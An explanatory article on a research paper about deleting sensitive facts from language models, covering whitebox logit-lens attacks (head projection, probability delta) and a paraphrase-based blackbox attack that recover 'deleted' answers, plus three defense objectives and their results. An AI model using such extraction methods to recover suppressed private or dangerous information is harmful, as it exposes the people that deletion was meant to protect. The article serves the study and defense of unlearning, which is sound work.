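# Vaidehi Patil's defense objectives for deleting sensitive information from language models

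## What counts as deleting a fact, and how the paper tests it

A large language model learns facts from its training text, including some its developers don't want it to have, such as a private person's phone number or instructions for a crime. The model spreads what it learns over billions of numerical weights, so a developer cannot delete the phone number as they would a row in a database. They could retrain the model without the offending text, but that is expensive. Researchers in a field called machine unlearning therefore look for ways to remove specific information from a trained model while keeping the rest.

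In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2024) asked how to tell whether such a deletion had worked, and proposed three training objectives, which they call defenses, to make it work better. Vaidehi Patil, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill whose thesis adviser is Mohit Bansal, and Peter Hase contributed equally to the paper.

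### Hidden states, the logit lens and model editing

The models in question are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers; GPT-J, the main test model here, has 28. At each layer it computes a vector for every token, the hidden state. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step from one layer to the next as

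$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $l$, $a$ is what attention adds (information from earlier tokens), and $m$ is what a small two-layer network called an MLP adds. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by an output matrix to get each vocabulary token's probability of coming next.

The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist described in 2020, applies the same output matrix to hidden states from earlier layers. For instance, it turns the hidden state at layer 17 into a probability distribution over the vocabulary, as if the model had stopped there. Because each layer adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it, these early distributions are often readable, and they drift toward the final answer over successive layers.

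Model editing changes a few weights in order to alter one specific fact. The best-known method is ROME, from Meng and colleagues, who treat one matrix inside an MLP as a memory that maps keys to values. The key $k_*$ is a vector that stands for the subject ("Space Needle"). The value $v_*$ is a vector that, when the layer outputs it, makes the model give the desired answer ("Paris" in place of "Seattle"). ROME finds $v_*$ by optimization and then writes the pair into the matrix $W$ with one small correction:

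$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}$$

$C$ summarizes the keys already in use, so that the correction disturbs them as little as possible, and $\Lambda$ is proportional to the difference between the new value and the old one. ROME edits a single layer, which is layer 6 by default in GPT-J. A successor, MEMIT, can change many facts at once. For a single fact, it differs from ROME only in that it spreads the correction over several layers, which are layers 5 to 7 in GPT-J.

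Neither method was built for deletion. Patil and colleagues use both as optimizers with different objectives, three of which are baselines. Empty Response raises the probability of an uninformative reply, either "I don't know" or the word "dummy". Fact Erasure lowers the probability of the true answer. Error Injection raises the probability of a false answer. This would be unsuitable for a real product, but it shows how well ordinary fact replacement works for deletion.

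### The case for judging deletion by extraction

Developers usually train chatbots to withhold sensitive information through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's replies and training makes the replies they prefer, including refusals, more likely. Patil and colleagues object that a model trained this way may still contain the information. Adversarial prompts can extract it, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can read the hidden states instead. The researchers also doubt that a refusal would satisfy a law that lets people demand removal of their data.

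A model can refuse to give an answer that is still stored in its weights, and a test that checks only replies will miss it. The 2023 preprint of the paper therefore recommends adding whitebox probes, which examine weights and hidden states, to the usual blackbox ones, which use only prompts and sampled outputs. Practice has been slow to change. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of unlearning methods, says that weight-based methods still rely on the assumption that answers to held-out questions are enough to show what knowledge remains.

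The standard that Patil and colleagues propose is adversarial. An attacker wants the answer $A$ to a question $Q$, runs some procedure on the edited model, and comes away with a set $C$ of candidate answers. The attack succeeds if $A$ is anywhere in the set. The size of the set, $B$, is the attack budget. Over $N$ deleted facts, with question $x_i$, true answer $y_i$ and candidate set $C_i$, the score for a model $M$ is

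$$\text{Attack-Success@}B(M) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\,y_i \in C_i\,]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the answer is in the set and 0 otherwise.

The paper gives three scenarios to justify allowing the attacker more than one guess. In *password attempts*, the attacker can check candidates, like a thief trying several answers to an account's security question. In *parallel pursuit*, the attacker doesn't need to know which candidate is right, because acting on all of them takes little effort. A harasser, for example, can easily write to ten email addresses. In *verification by the data owner*, the "attacker" is the person concerned, or a regulator, who already knows the answer and wants it deleted. Someone who asks for their work address to be deleted has reason to complain if the model still reliably includes it in a short list of candidates. Earlier work had mostly counted an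 extraction only if the first guess was right, which the preprint calls "an overly strict standard" for these situations.

A successful attack is evidence that the deletion failed, but if an attack fails, a better one devised later might still recover the fact. The preprint suggests that defenses may always lag behind new attacks.

### Three attacks

The paper's running example is the prompt "The Autonomous University of Madrid is in", for which an edit has "deleted" the answer "Spain". Two of the attacks are whitebox, and both rely on the deleted answer often rising in the logit-lens distributions of the middle layers and then disappearing before the last layer.

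The **head projection attack** collects the $k$ most probable tokens from the logit lens at each layer in a chosen set $L$, so the budget is $B = k|L|$. For GPT-J, the best allocation of 20 candidates was four tokens from each of layers 17 to 21. In the paper's illustration, one layer's top four tokens are Madrid, Spain, Catalonia and Barcelona, and the attack succeeds because they include the deleted answer.

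The **probability delta attack** subtracts each layer's probability distribution from the next layer's and collects the tokens whose probability changed most, on the theory that a deleted answer's probability has to rise quickly and fall quickly. It can collect the tokens that rose most, those that fell most, or both. On GPT-J, the best version took only the two tokens that rose most at each of ten layers.

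The **input rephrasing attack** needs only blackbox access. An edit made for one wording of a prompt often doesn't work on other wordings, so the attacker gives the model paraphrases and samples its replies. For example, "The Autonomous University of Madrid is located in the country of" may produce "Spain" even when the original prompt does not. The 20 candidates come from four paraphrases with five samples each.

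Some of the test conditions favor the attacker more than real conditions would. The researchers chose layers and allocations on a separate set of 100 facts whose answers they knew, which a real attacker could imitate by deleting some known facts from a copy of the model. The paraphrases are harder to justify. The researchers used a program to paraphrase the whole sentence, including the answer, kept the versions that ended in the answer, and then cut off that last word. A data owner could do this, but an attacker who does not know the answer could paraphrase only the question. The paper does not measure how much worse that would do.

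### Damage, set-up and results

A model with all its knowledge wiped would resist every attack but be useless, so the paper also measures how much an edit damages other knowledge. Patil and colleagues aim to minimize Attack-Success@$B$ plus $\lambda$ times damage. They report the two parts separately because the right $\lambda$ depends on how bad a leak would be in a given use. Random Δ-Acc is the accuracy lost on 100 randomly sampled facts after each edit. Neighborhood Δ-Acc is the accuracy lost on prompts with the same relation and the same true answer, such as prompts about other institutions in Spain. These facts are the most likely to be damaged along with the target. They also report the older Rewrite Score, which measures how far the edit moved the target's probability in the intended direction, where 100 means the full change.

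The facts come from two public datasets. CounterFact contains sentences to complete, and zsRE contains short questions drawn from Wikipedia. Deletion can only be tested on facts the model already knows, so the researchers kept only facts that GPT-J got right before the edit. Each fact also needed a one-token answer to which GPT-J gave a probability of at least 2%. That left 587 facts from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE. Each edit deletes one fact.

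The table gives the results against Empty Response with the "dummy" target, in percent, at a budget of 20.

| Model, editor, dataset | Head projection | Probability delta | Input rephrasing | Random Δ-Acc | Neighborhood Δ-Acc | Rewrite Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME, CounterFact | 36.8 | 37.7 | 29.0 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 99.6 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT, CounterFact | 67.1 | 72.6 | 49.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 87.5 |
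| GPT-J, ROME, zsRE | 36.8 | 59.1 | 13.0 | 0.1 | – | 99.8 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT, zsRE | 88.6 | 88.1 | 29.3 | 0.1 | – | 91.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, ROME, CounterFact | 62.1 | 62.9 | 56.1 | 3.1 | 15.2 | 74.6 |

The top row shows the paper's main result. The edit is nearly perfect by the Rewrite Score, but whitebox attacks recover 38% of the deleted facts and the blackbox attack recovers 29%. The probability delta attack recovers 18% with a single guess. Success rates for all three attacks level off at around 20 candidates. The whitebox attacks succeed more often, about 55% of the time on the same facts, when the edit's target is "I don't know" instead of "dummy", and a real product would be more likely to reply "I don't know".

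MEMIT looks much worse than ROME, reaching 89% on zsRE. The authors suggest that spreading an edit over several layers might leave more for an attacker to find. But MEMIT also does less damage and has lower Rewrite Scores, so its edits may be weaker. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

Among the baselines, Fact Erasure resisted attacks best on CounterFact with ROME, with success rates of 22% for head projection, 25% for probability delta and 23% for rephrasing. But its neighborhood loss was 8.7 points, compared with 3.8 for Empty Response. Error Injection gave almost no protection against whitebox attacks there, with head projection finding the true answer 99% of the time. This is consistent with how ROME works. It optimizes the model's final output, and the baseline objectives don't penalize the right answer for appearing at layer 17 if something else has overtaken it by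 layer 28. Two of the proposed defenses do penalize this, which sharply reduces whitebox success.

### Would guessing do as well?

An attacker with twenty guesses at the country where a university is located will often name the right one, even without a language model. To tell whether the 38% reflects a leak, we need to know how often an attacker would succeed against a model that had truly lost the fact. The paper doesn't report this baseline.

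The paper does include the opposite comparison, though by accident. In an appendix, the authors try a different editor, constrained fine-tuning, which fails to change the model at all when combined with one of the defenses (Rewrite Score 0, damage 0). Against this effectively unedited GPT-J, head projection succeeds on 99% of CounterFact facts, probability delta on 97% and rephrasing on 76%. So ROME with Empty Response did hide a good deal, but it is unclear how much of the remaining 38% attack success comes from traces of the deleted fact and how much from guesses that would succeed without them.

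*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) gives a rough idea of how often blind guessing succeeds. It tested a strategy that always names the most common answer for each kind of question, using facts with one-token answers. With one guess, the strategy was right 23.1% of the time on average across relations, though results varied widely (a standard deviation of 21 points). The sample is not Patil's, so the comparison is only indicative, but 23% is higher than the 18% that the best attack achieved with one guess. Blind guessing would succeed more often with twenty guesses.

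However, the attacks don't choose candidates the way a sensible guesser would. The lists in the paper's illustration contain "Downtown", "Conjunction" and "the", and head projection can collect the same word from five neighboring layers, so 20 candidates may include only a handful of countries. Whitebox scores also fall to around 2% against the best hidden-state defense, which would not happen if the attacks merely guessed well. I think a real part of the 38% is leakage, but the published numbers don't show how large a part.

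The example raises a further difficulty, because the university has Madrid in its name. *E-BERT* (2019), a paper on the language model BERT, describes "name-based reasoning", in which a model guesses, for example, that a person with an Italian-sounding name speaks Italian. The model can score well this way without knowing anything about the person. Similarly, a model that had lost every fact about the Autonomous University of Madrid could still infer "Spain" from "Madrid", and no one would want an edit to break that link.

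Something similar happens with personal data. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-examined apparent leaks of email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. They scored how much of each target already appeared in the prompt, as when a person's name makes up most of the address. The average overlap was about 0.9 for successful email extractions and 0.5 for failures. When they kept only low-overlap prompts, recovery fell to near zero. Their measure counts shared characters, so it would miss the link between Madrid and Spain, but the lesson about controls still applies.

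Later work builds a control for guessing into the removal test. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) give the attacker some of the supposedly removed facts and ask for others that cannot be guessed from them. For information learned in pretraining, fine-tuning on the first group recovered 88% of the original accuracy on the second. Easy questions therefore don't fully explain why deletion appears weak.

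The objection that an attacker could guess the answer by luck applies more to the test data than to the standard for deletion. A ten-digit phone number has up to ten billion possible values, so if twenty candidates included the right one 38% of the time, luck would not explain it. But CounterFact and zsRE contain public facts with one-token answers, and training text may repeat those facts many times. A phone number is several tokens long and may have appeared only once. Later tests on private data examine whether such information is easier or harder to delete.

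### Removal, suppression and the law

The data-owner scenario assumes that complying with a deletion law means preventing extraction. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) argue that "unlearning" covers two goals. Removal means that the targeted training data no longer influences the model, and the standard method is to retrain without that data. Suppression means that the model becomes less likely to output certain content. Cooper and colleagues classify model editing as suppression and cite ROME as an example. Patil and colleagues present their edits as deletion from the weights, so the disagreement is partly about what deletion means.

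For suppression, the extraction test is close to what Cooper and colleagues describe. They expect regulators to ask for reasonable effort and to judge it by how hard the information is to extract afterwards, for example through red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Attack-Success@$B$ measures that difficulty. Cooper and colleagues also point to a 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that let Google hide search results without deleting the underlying data. The damage measures address another of their concerns, that unlearning one thing disturbs others.

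*Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 law review article by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, concludes that for regulators who read erasure rights literally, only retraining-style or formally certified methods give a defensible assurance that the data is gone. An extraction score, however low, does not give that assurance. Conversely, a model retrained without any pages about the Autonomous University of Madrid would meet a demand for removal but could still fail the extraction test by listing Spain among its twenty candidates.

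## Removing the answer from hidden states

The baseline objectives don't penalize the answer in the middle layers, so whitebox attacks can still find it there. In their conference slides, Patil and colleagues describe the remedy as deleting information "wherever it appears in model". Their head-projection and max-entropy defenses try to do this by including the middle layers in the objective.

### The two losses

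Both losses use the logit lens. For a given prompt, let $D^{(\ell)}$ be the logit-lens distribution over the vocabulary at layer $\ell$, and let $L$ be the set of layers to protect, including the last one. The head-projection defense minimizes

$$\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L}\max\left(0,\; D^{(\ell)}_{\text{answer}} - D^{(\ell)}_{k} + m\right)$$

Here $|L|$ is the number of protected layers, $D^{(\ell)}_{\text{answer}}$ is the probability of the deleted answer at layer $\ell$, $D^{(\ell)}_{k}$ is the probability of the $k$-th most probable token there, and $m$ is a small margin. The head projection attack collects the top $k$ tokens, so it misses the answer at any layer where the answer ranks below $k$. A layer adds nothing to the loss once the answer's probability is at least $m$ below that of the $k$-th token. Patil and colleagues let the optimizer adjust both probabilities, so it can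 lower the answer's, raise the $k$-th token's, or do both.

The max-entropy defense instead maximizes

$$-\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L}\sum_{y \in V} D^{(\ell)}_{y}\log D^{(\ell)}_{y}$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary and $D^{(\ell)}_{y}$ is the probability of token $y$ at layer $\ell$. The inner sum, with the minus sign, is the entropy of the distribution, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. It is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log |V|$, when all tokens are equally likely. The deleted answer has no special place in this formula.

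An editing method such as ROME or MEMIT has to optimize each loss. ROME normally searches for a value vector $v_*$ that makes the model give a desired answer, but here it searches for one that minimizes the loss. Patil's team keeps a term that Meng and colleagues included in the search to limit changes to the model's predictions about what kind of thing the subject is. At each step, the search substitutes a trial vector for the output of the layer-6 MLP at the subject's last token, runs the rest of the model, computes the loss from the later layers, and adjusts the vector. A single vector at the word "Madrid" therefore has to change the distributions at the end of the prompt in all 15 of GPT-J's protected layers.

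Neither loss specifies what the model should reply instead. If max-entropy fully succeeded at the last layer, the next word would be close to random, and a product would need another mechanism to produce a sensible refusal.

### A toy example

Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens, the attacker takes the top three ($k=3$), and the margin is $m=0.05$. The table gives invented probabilities at one layer for the prompt about the Autonomous University of Madrid, where "Spain" is the answer to delete.

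| | Before the edit | Answer pushed down | Nearly flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.199 |
| **Spain (answer)** | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.204 |
| Catalonia | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.199 |
| Barcelona | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.199 |
| the | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.199 |
| Head-projection loss | 0.10 | 0 | 0.055 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.54 | 1.50 | 1.61 |

Before the edit, the answer has probability 0.25 and the third-ranked token has probability 0.20, so the head-projection loss is $0.25 - 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.10$. In the middle column, the answer has fallen to 0.10, while the third-ranked token, now "Barcelona", still has probability 0.20. The expression inside the maximum is $0.10 - 0.20 + 0.05 = -0.05$, so the loss is 0, and the attacker collects "Madrid", "Catalonia" and "Barcelona".

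The entropy before the edit is $-(0.30\ln 0.30 + 0.25\ln 0.25 + 0.20\ln 0.20 + 0.15\ln 0.15 + 0.10\ln 0.10) \approx 1.54$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The maximum for five tokens is $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$. Lowering the answer's probability reduced the entropy to 1.50, so an edit that is perfect by the head-projection loss can make the max-entropy loss worse.

An almost flat distribution can still rank the answer first. In the last column, the entropy equals its maximum to three decimal places, but "Spain" is still the most probable token, so the attacker would collect it. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which token has which, so swapping the probabilities of "Spain" and "Madrid" in the first column would leave it at 1.54.

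One likely reason max-entropy keeps the answer out of the attacker's list in practice is the size of a real vocabulary. GPT-J has about 50,000 tokens, and once the answer has lost its large advantage, thousands of others can overtake it through tiny differences. Another possible reason is an extra loss term in the code. Patil, Hase and Bansal switch on the Fact Erasure setting for both hidden-state defenses in *Information Deletion Attacks and Defenses* (2023), the instructions for their code. The paper's formulas contain no such term, but if the code adds one, the optimizer lowers the answer's final probability directly while the entropy loss flattens the rest.

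### Results across models and editors

The table gives the percentage of deleted facts that each whitebox attack recovered with 20 candidates. The last two columns are the new defenses.

| Model, editor, dataset | Attack | Empty Response | Fact Erasure | Head-projection defense | Max-entropy defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME, CounterFact | Head projection | 36.8 | 22.2 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
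| | Probability delta | 37.7 | 25.4 | 20.3 | 2.4 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT, CounterFact | Head projection | 67.1 | 39.2 | 19.4 | 34.2 |
| | Probability delta | 72.6 | 46.2 | 38.3 | 39.0 |
| GPT-J, ROME, zsRE | Head projection | 36.8 | 41.4 | 31.3 | 2.9 |
| | Probability delta | 59.1 | 43.8 | 56.8 | 2.4 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT, zsRE | Head projection | 88.6 | 42.5 | 53.5 | 39.9 |
| | Probability delta | 88.1 | 42.1 | 72.5 | 38.1 |
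| Llama-2-7B, ROME, CounterFact | Head projection | 62.1 | 15.9 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| | Probability delta | 62.9 | 26.0 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| GPT2-XL, ROME, CounterFact | Head projection | 28.1 | 35.6 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| | Probability delta | 34.3 | 40.9 | 41.4 | 41.4 |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT, CounterFact | Head projection | 87.0 | 55.6 | 21.0 | 21.9 |
| | Probability delta | 89.7 | 41.7 | 41.3 | 61.3 |
| GPT-J, constrained fine-tuning, CounterFact | Head projection | 78.9 | 47.5 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
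| | Probability delta | 80.7 | 93.0 | 96.8 | 96.9 |

The max-entropy defense works best on GPT-J with ROME. On CounterFact, the attacks recover only 10 and 14 of the 587 facts, and the results on zsRE are almost as good. The head-projection defense is much less consistent across attacks. On CounterFact, it lowers the success rate of the head projection attack from 22.2% under Fact Erasure to 4.4%, but that of the probability delta attack only from 25.4% to 20.3%.

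The toy example suggests why. With the third-ranked token at 0.20, the answer could rise from 0.01 at one layer to 0.10 at the next without penalty, because it would still be well below the top three. But that could be the largest rise of any token between those layers, and the probability delta attack collects the tokens that rise most. A flat distribution leaves less room for the answer's probability to rise this way.

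On zsRE with ROME, the head projection attack still succeeds 31.3% of the time against the head-projection defense, which was designed to stop it. The cause must be incomplete optimization or imprecision when ROME writes the result into the weights. The attack uses the same prompt as the edit and only uses layers that the defense protects. If the loss had reached zero in those layers, with $k$ at least as large as the attacker's four, the attack could not have succeeded. The averaging in the formula may contribute, because the optimizer can leave the answer exposed in one layer if that improves the other fourteen, and an attacker needs only one layer to recover the answer.

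Patil and colleagues measure the gain from max-entropy against Fact Erasure, which they call the strongest baseline. Fact Erasure is the strongest on CounterFact, but on zsRE with ROME, Error Injection resisted the head projection attack better. The attack succeeded 20.7% of the time against Error Injection and 41.4% against Fact Erasure. With max-entropy the rate was 2.9%, a large improvement on both.

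With MEMIT on GPT-J, max-entropy only slightly lowers the head projection attack's success rate, from 39.2% under Fact Erasure to 34.2% on CounterFact and from 42.5% to 39.9% on zsRE. The head-projection defense does better than max-entropy on CounterFact, but on zsRE it is worse than Fact Erasure against both attacks.

MEMIT's design gives some support to the idea that its poor results come from weaker edits, and not from spreading the edit over several layers. ROME requires the edited matrix to return exactly $v_*$ for the subject's key. MEMIT, as *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) describes it, minimizes the squared error over the new fact and the old ones together, so it accepts some error on the new fact in order to protect the others. For a single fact with key $k_*$, its update formula implies that a layer's output moves by only a fraction of the intended change:

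$$\frac{s}{1+s}, \qquad s = k_*^{T} C_0^{-1} k_*$$

$C_0$ is a summary of the old keys multiplied by a weight, typically 15,000. A larger weight on the old facts makes $s$ smaller and reduces how much of the change takes effect. The edited model may therefore produce a different vector from the one that satisfied the loss during the search.

The Rewrite Scores fit this explanation. On CounterFact, max-entropy scores 99.7 with ROME and 96.4 with MEMIT, so about twelve times as much of the answer's final probability remains after the MEMIT edit. Running MEMIT on layer 6 alone would help test the explanation, because it would remove the spreading but keep the softer constraint.

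Constrained fine-tuning fails with both losses, with Rewrite Scores of 0.17 for the head-projection defense and 0.00 for max-entropy. This editor adjusts the same layer-6 matrix by ordinary gradient descent, with a cap on how much each weight can change. The cap can't fully explain the failure, because Fact Erasure reached a Rewrite Score of 95.9 with the same editor. The difference is also puzzling if the code really adds a Fact Erasure term to both defenses, because that term should have lowered the answer's probability here too. Because these edits failed, they don't show how well either loss resists attack once an editor has optimized it.

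### "38% to 2.4%"

Patil and colleagues write in their list of contributions that their approach reduces whitebox attack success from 38% to 2.4% "without further damaging model knowledge". These are the success rates of the probability delta attack on GPT-J with ROME and CounterFact, 38% under Empty Response and 2.4% under max-entropy.

The damage claim does not hold for that comparison. Empty Response lowered accuracy on neighboring facts by 3.76 points, and max-entropy lowered it by 6.27, two-thirds more. Max-entropy also lowered accuracy on random facts slightly more, by 0.69 points instead of 0.54. The claim holds against Fact Erasure, which lowered accuracy on neighboring facts by 8.74 points, but in that comparison the reduction in attack success is from 25% to 2.4%.

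I still think this is a good trade for information that could do real harm. Max-entropy loses 2.5 more points of neighborhood accuracy than Empty Response, but it prevents extraction of another 35% of the facts. The paper's combined objective is attack success plus $\lambda$ times damage. If damage is the drop in neighborhood accuracy, max-entropy is the better choice unless $\lambda$ is greater than 14.

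The evidence on damage is more limited elsewhere. The zsRE results include no neighborhood measure. On Llama-2-7B, max-entropy had the largest neighborhood loss of the six objectives, at 17.1 points, compared with 15.2 for Empty Response and 16.2 for Fact Erasure. Most of this loss seems to come from using ROME on this model, since five of the six objectives had losses of at least 15 points. In the preprint, Patil and colleagues say that ROME works less well on Llama-2-7B than on GPT-J.

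The headline result also applies only to whitebox attacks. On their conference poster, Patil and colleagues give it as "38% to 2%" and add that it does not transfer to blackbox attacks.

### How unforeseen was the second attack?

Patil and colleagues designed both losses to counter the head projection attack, and they present the probability delta attack as an "unforeseen" test. Their account of the result changed between versions, although the whitebox results did not. In the introduction to the 2023 preprint, they wrote that the defenses "fare worse" on attacks they were not designed for, including the blackbox attack. In the published introduction, they wrote that the defenses "fare well" on a second whitebox attack. On GPT-J with ROME, "fare well" is accurate for max-entropy but not for the head-projection defense.

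Patil and colleagues protected the layers that the attacks use, plus the later layers up to the last one. This choice also makes the attack less of a surprise than the word "unforeseen" implies.

| Model | Head projection attack | Probability delta attack | Protected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 17–21 | 8–9, 16–23 | 8–9, 16–28 |
| GPT2-XL | 41–45 | 36–45 | 36–48 |
| Llama-2-7B | 23–27 | 21–30 | 23–32 |

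In GPT-J, the protected set includes layers 8 and 9 because the probability delta attack uses them, though the head projection attack never does. So the defense wasn't designed for the probability delta attack's method of picking tokens, but the researchers already knew which layers that attack would use. A stricter test would have chosen the protected layers from the head projection attack alone.

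Llama-2-7B comes closest to that test. Its protected set starts at layer 23, while the probability delta attack starts at layer 21, so two of the attack's ten layers had no direct protection. Both defenses still kept the attack's success rate below 5%, compared with 26% under Fact Erasure. This is the paper's best evidence that the protection transfers to unprotected layers, but it is limited because the other eight layers were protected.

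On GPT2-XL, however, protecting the right layers was evidently not enough. All ten of the attack's layers were in the protected set, yet with ROME the probability delta attack succeeded 41.4% of the time against both defenses, slightly more often than against Fact Erasure. The two defenses have identical scores on both whitebox attacks, which is odd for such different losses and might be a copying error. But with MEMIT on the same model, where the scores do differ, the probability delta attack still succeeded 41.3% of the time against the head-projection defense and 61.3% against max-entropy, compared with 41.7% against Fact Erasure.

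An attacker who knew about the defense could also target layers it doesn't protect. The paper gives one set of attack layers per model, regardless of the defense, and GPT-J's protected set skips layers 10 to 15. Those layers may be safe anyway, because the edit at layer 6 affects every later layer, and a vector that flattens the distributions at layers 9 and 16 may also flatten those in between. Patil and colleagues don't report attacking layers 10 to 15.

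A low logit-lens score might also mean that an edit has hidden the fact from the logit lens without removing it. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that ROME and MEMIT suppress the original fact rather than overwrite it. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, used learned prompts to recover original answers from edited models. Both groups studied edits that replace one answer with another, so their results may not apply to edits made with these losses. *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) tests these losses again, on a model that takes both images and text.

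## Deleting across paraphrases, and the gap no defense closed

The two hidden-state defenses train on a single wording of the question. An attacker without access to the weights can rephrase it, so Patil and colleagues designed a third objective to counter this input rephrasing attack. The objective didn't work, and it is hard to tell whether the idea or the editing method caused the failure.

### How the input-rephrasing defense works

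The defense adds reworded versions of the question to the training objective. The paraphrasing program that serves the attack, a model called DIPPER, writes these versions too. Patil and colleagues run it under 48 combinations of settings that control how many words it changes, how much it reorders them and how freely it samples, and use five of the resulting prompts for each fact. The editor then lowers the probability of the answer $y$ after the original prompt $x$ and after the set of paraphrases $X^p$, all at once:

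$$\min_{M}\; \sum_{x' \in \{x\}\,\cup\, X^{p}} p(y \mid x'; M)$$

Without the paraphrases, this objective is Fact Erasure, so comparing the two shows what the paraphrases add. With ROME, the search has to find one value vector that makes "Spain" unlikely after six different prompts about the Autonomous University of Madrid.

The attacker draws 20 samples, five from each of four paraphrases. If the answer still has a 3.4% chance of appearing in each sample, it will appear at least once about half the time. To keep the attacker's chance of success at 5%, the edit has to reduce the probability per sample to about 0.26%, on wordings it was not trained on.

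### Results against the rephrasing attack

The table gives the percentage of deleted facts that the rephrasing attack recovered under each objective. "FT" is constrained fine-tuning.

| Model, editor, dataset | Empty Response | Fact Erasure | Error Injection | Head-projection defense | Max-entropy defense | Input-rephrasing defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME, CounterFact | 29.0 | 22.8 | 20.1 | 27.8 | 27.9 | 29.3 |
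| GPT-J, MEMIT, CounterFact | 49.3 | 34.1 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 50.8 | 41.9 |
| GPT-J, ROME, zsRE | 13.0 | 15.6 | 10.4 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 29.1 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT, zsRE | 29.3 | 22.2 | 32.6 | 28.2 | 29.7 | 27.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, ROME, CounterFact | 56.1 | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.1 | 52.9 | 70.1 |
| GPT2-XL, ROME, CounterFact | 5.6 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 27.4 |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT, CounterFact | 50.4 | 17.7 | 31.7 | 18.0 | 18.1 | 32.3 |
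| GPT-J, FT, CounterFact | 61.7 | 29.1 | – | 75.8 | 75.8 | 13.1 |
| GPT2-XL, FT, CounterFact | 59.1 | 50.4 | 60.1 | – | – | 52.7 |

The paper has no results for the hidden-state defenses with fine-tuning on GPT2-XL. Its Error Injection row for fine-tuning on GPT-J repeats four figures from the Llama-2-7B results, apparently by mistake, so the table omits that entry.

With ROME and MEMIT, the attack succeeded more often against the input-rephrasing defense than against plain Fact Erasure in all seven settings. With ROME, this defense was always the worst of the six objectives, although on GPT-J with CounterFact it was only 0.3 points worse than Empty Response.

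Patil and colleagues write that the defense "never outperforms baselines", which is true of Fact Erasure with these two editors but too strong as a general claim. With MEMIT, the defense beat Empty Response in all three settings, by a large margin on GPT2-XL (32.3% against 50.4%).

The defense also left facts more exposed to whitebox attacks than Fact Erasure did. On GPT-J with ROME and CounterFact, the head projection attack succeeded 56.4% of the time, compared with 22.2% under Fact Erasure. On zsRE with the same editor, the figures were 84.8% and 41.4%. Fact Erasure did better in 13 of the 14 whitebox comparisons using ROME and MEMIT.

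The researchers confirmed that the defense works when the attacker uses the same paraphrases the editor trained on, but they write that it fails "when attacking paraphrases differ at all". They give no figures for this check. DIPPER generated both sets of paraphrases, so the attack did not depend on an unusual style of question. The edit apparently fitted five particular sentences and did not carry over to similar ones.

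### Did the idea fail, or the editing method?

ROME's design suggests two ways a paraphrase could escape an edit, though Patil and colleagues did not test either.

ROME writes its correction for one key $k_*$, the vector that stands for the subject. If a new wording produces a different key $k'$, the update formula gives

$$\hat{W}k' = Wk' + \frac{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k'}{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

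The fraction is 1 when the keys match, and usually smaller when they don't, so the edited layer makes only part of the intended change. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar GPT-J's keys are for an original and a rephrased prompt. The average cosine similarity fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. Edits at later layers also carried over to rephrased questions much less often. Patil and colleagues edited layer 6, where the keys are still fairly similar, so changes in the key are probably only part of the explanation.

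They can't explain the paper's own example. Both "The Autonomous University of Madrid is in" and "The Autonomous University of Madrid is located in the country of" begin with the subject. GPT-J processes text from left to right, so the words after "Madrid" cannot affect the key there, and the edited layer produces the same vector for both prompts. "Spain" can still return because the later layers combine that vector with different words, and the search for $v_*$ only checked the result after "is in".

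Training on paraphrases should help with this second problem, since it checks the result after several endings. Yet the defense did worse than Fact Erasure on new wordings, even though its search could in principle have found the same vector, possibly because it found a weaker edit. On GPT-J with ROME and zsRE, its Rewrite Score was 80.6, compared with 94.8 for Fact Erasure, so almost four times as much of the answer's original probability remained. On Llama-2-7B, the defense scored 68.2, compared with 98.5 for Fact Erasure, and it also did less neighborhood damage, 4.7 points compared with 16.2. But GPT2-XL with ROME doesn't fit this explanation well. The defense had a slightly higher Rewrite Score than Fact Erasure on that model, yet the rephrasing attack succeeded 27.4% of the time against the defense and 6.1% against Fact Erasure.

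Constrained fine-tuning of GPT-J allows a fairer test of the idea because the two objectives were equally strong there. Both had a Rewrite Score of 95.9 and a neighborhood loss of 27.0 points. Adding the paraphrases cut the attack's success rate from 29.1% to 13.1%.
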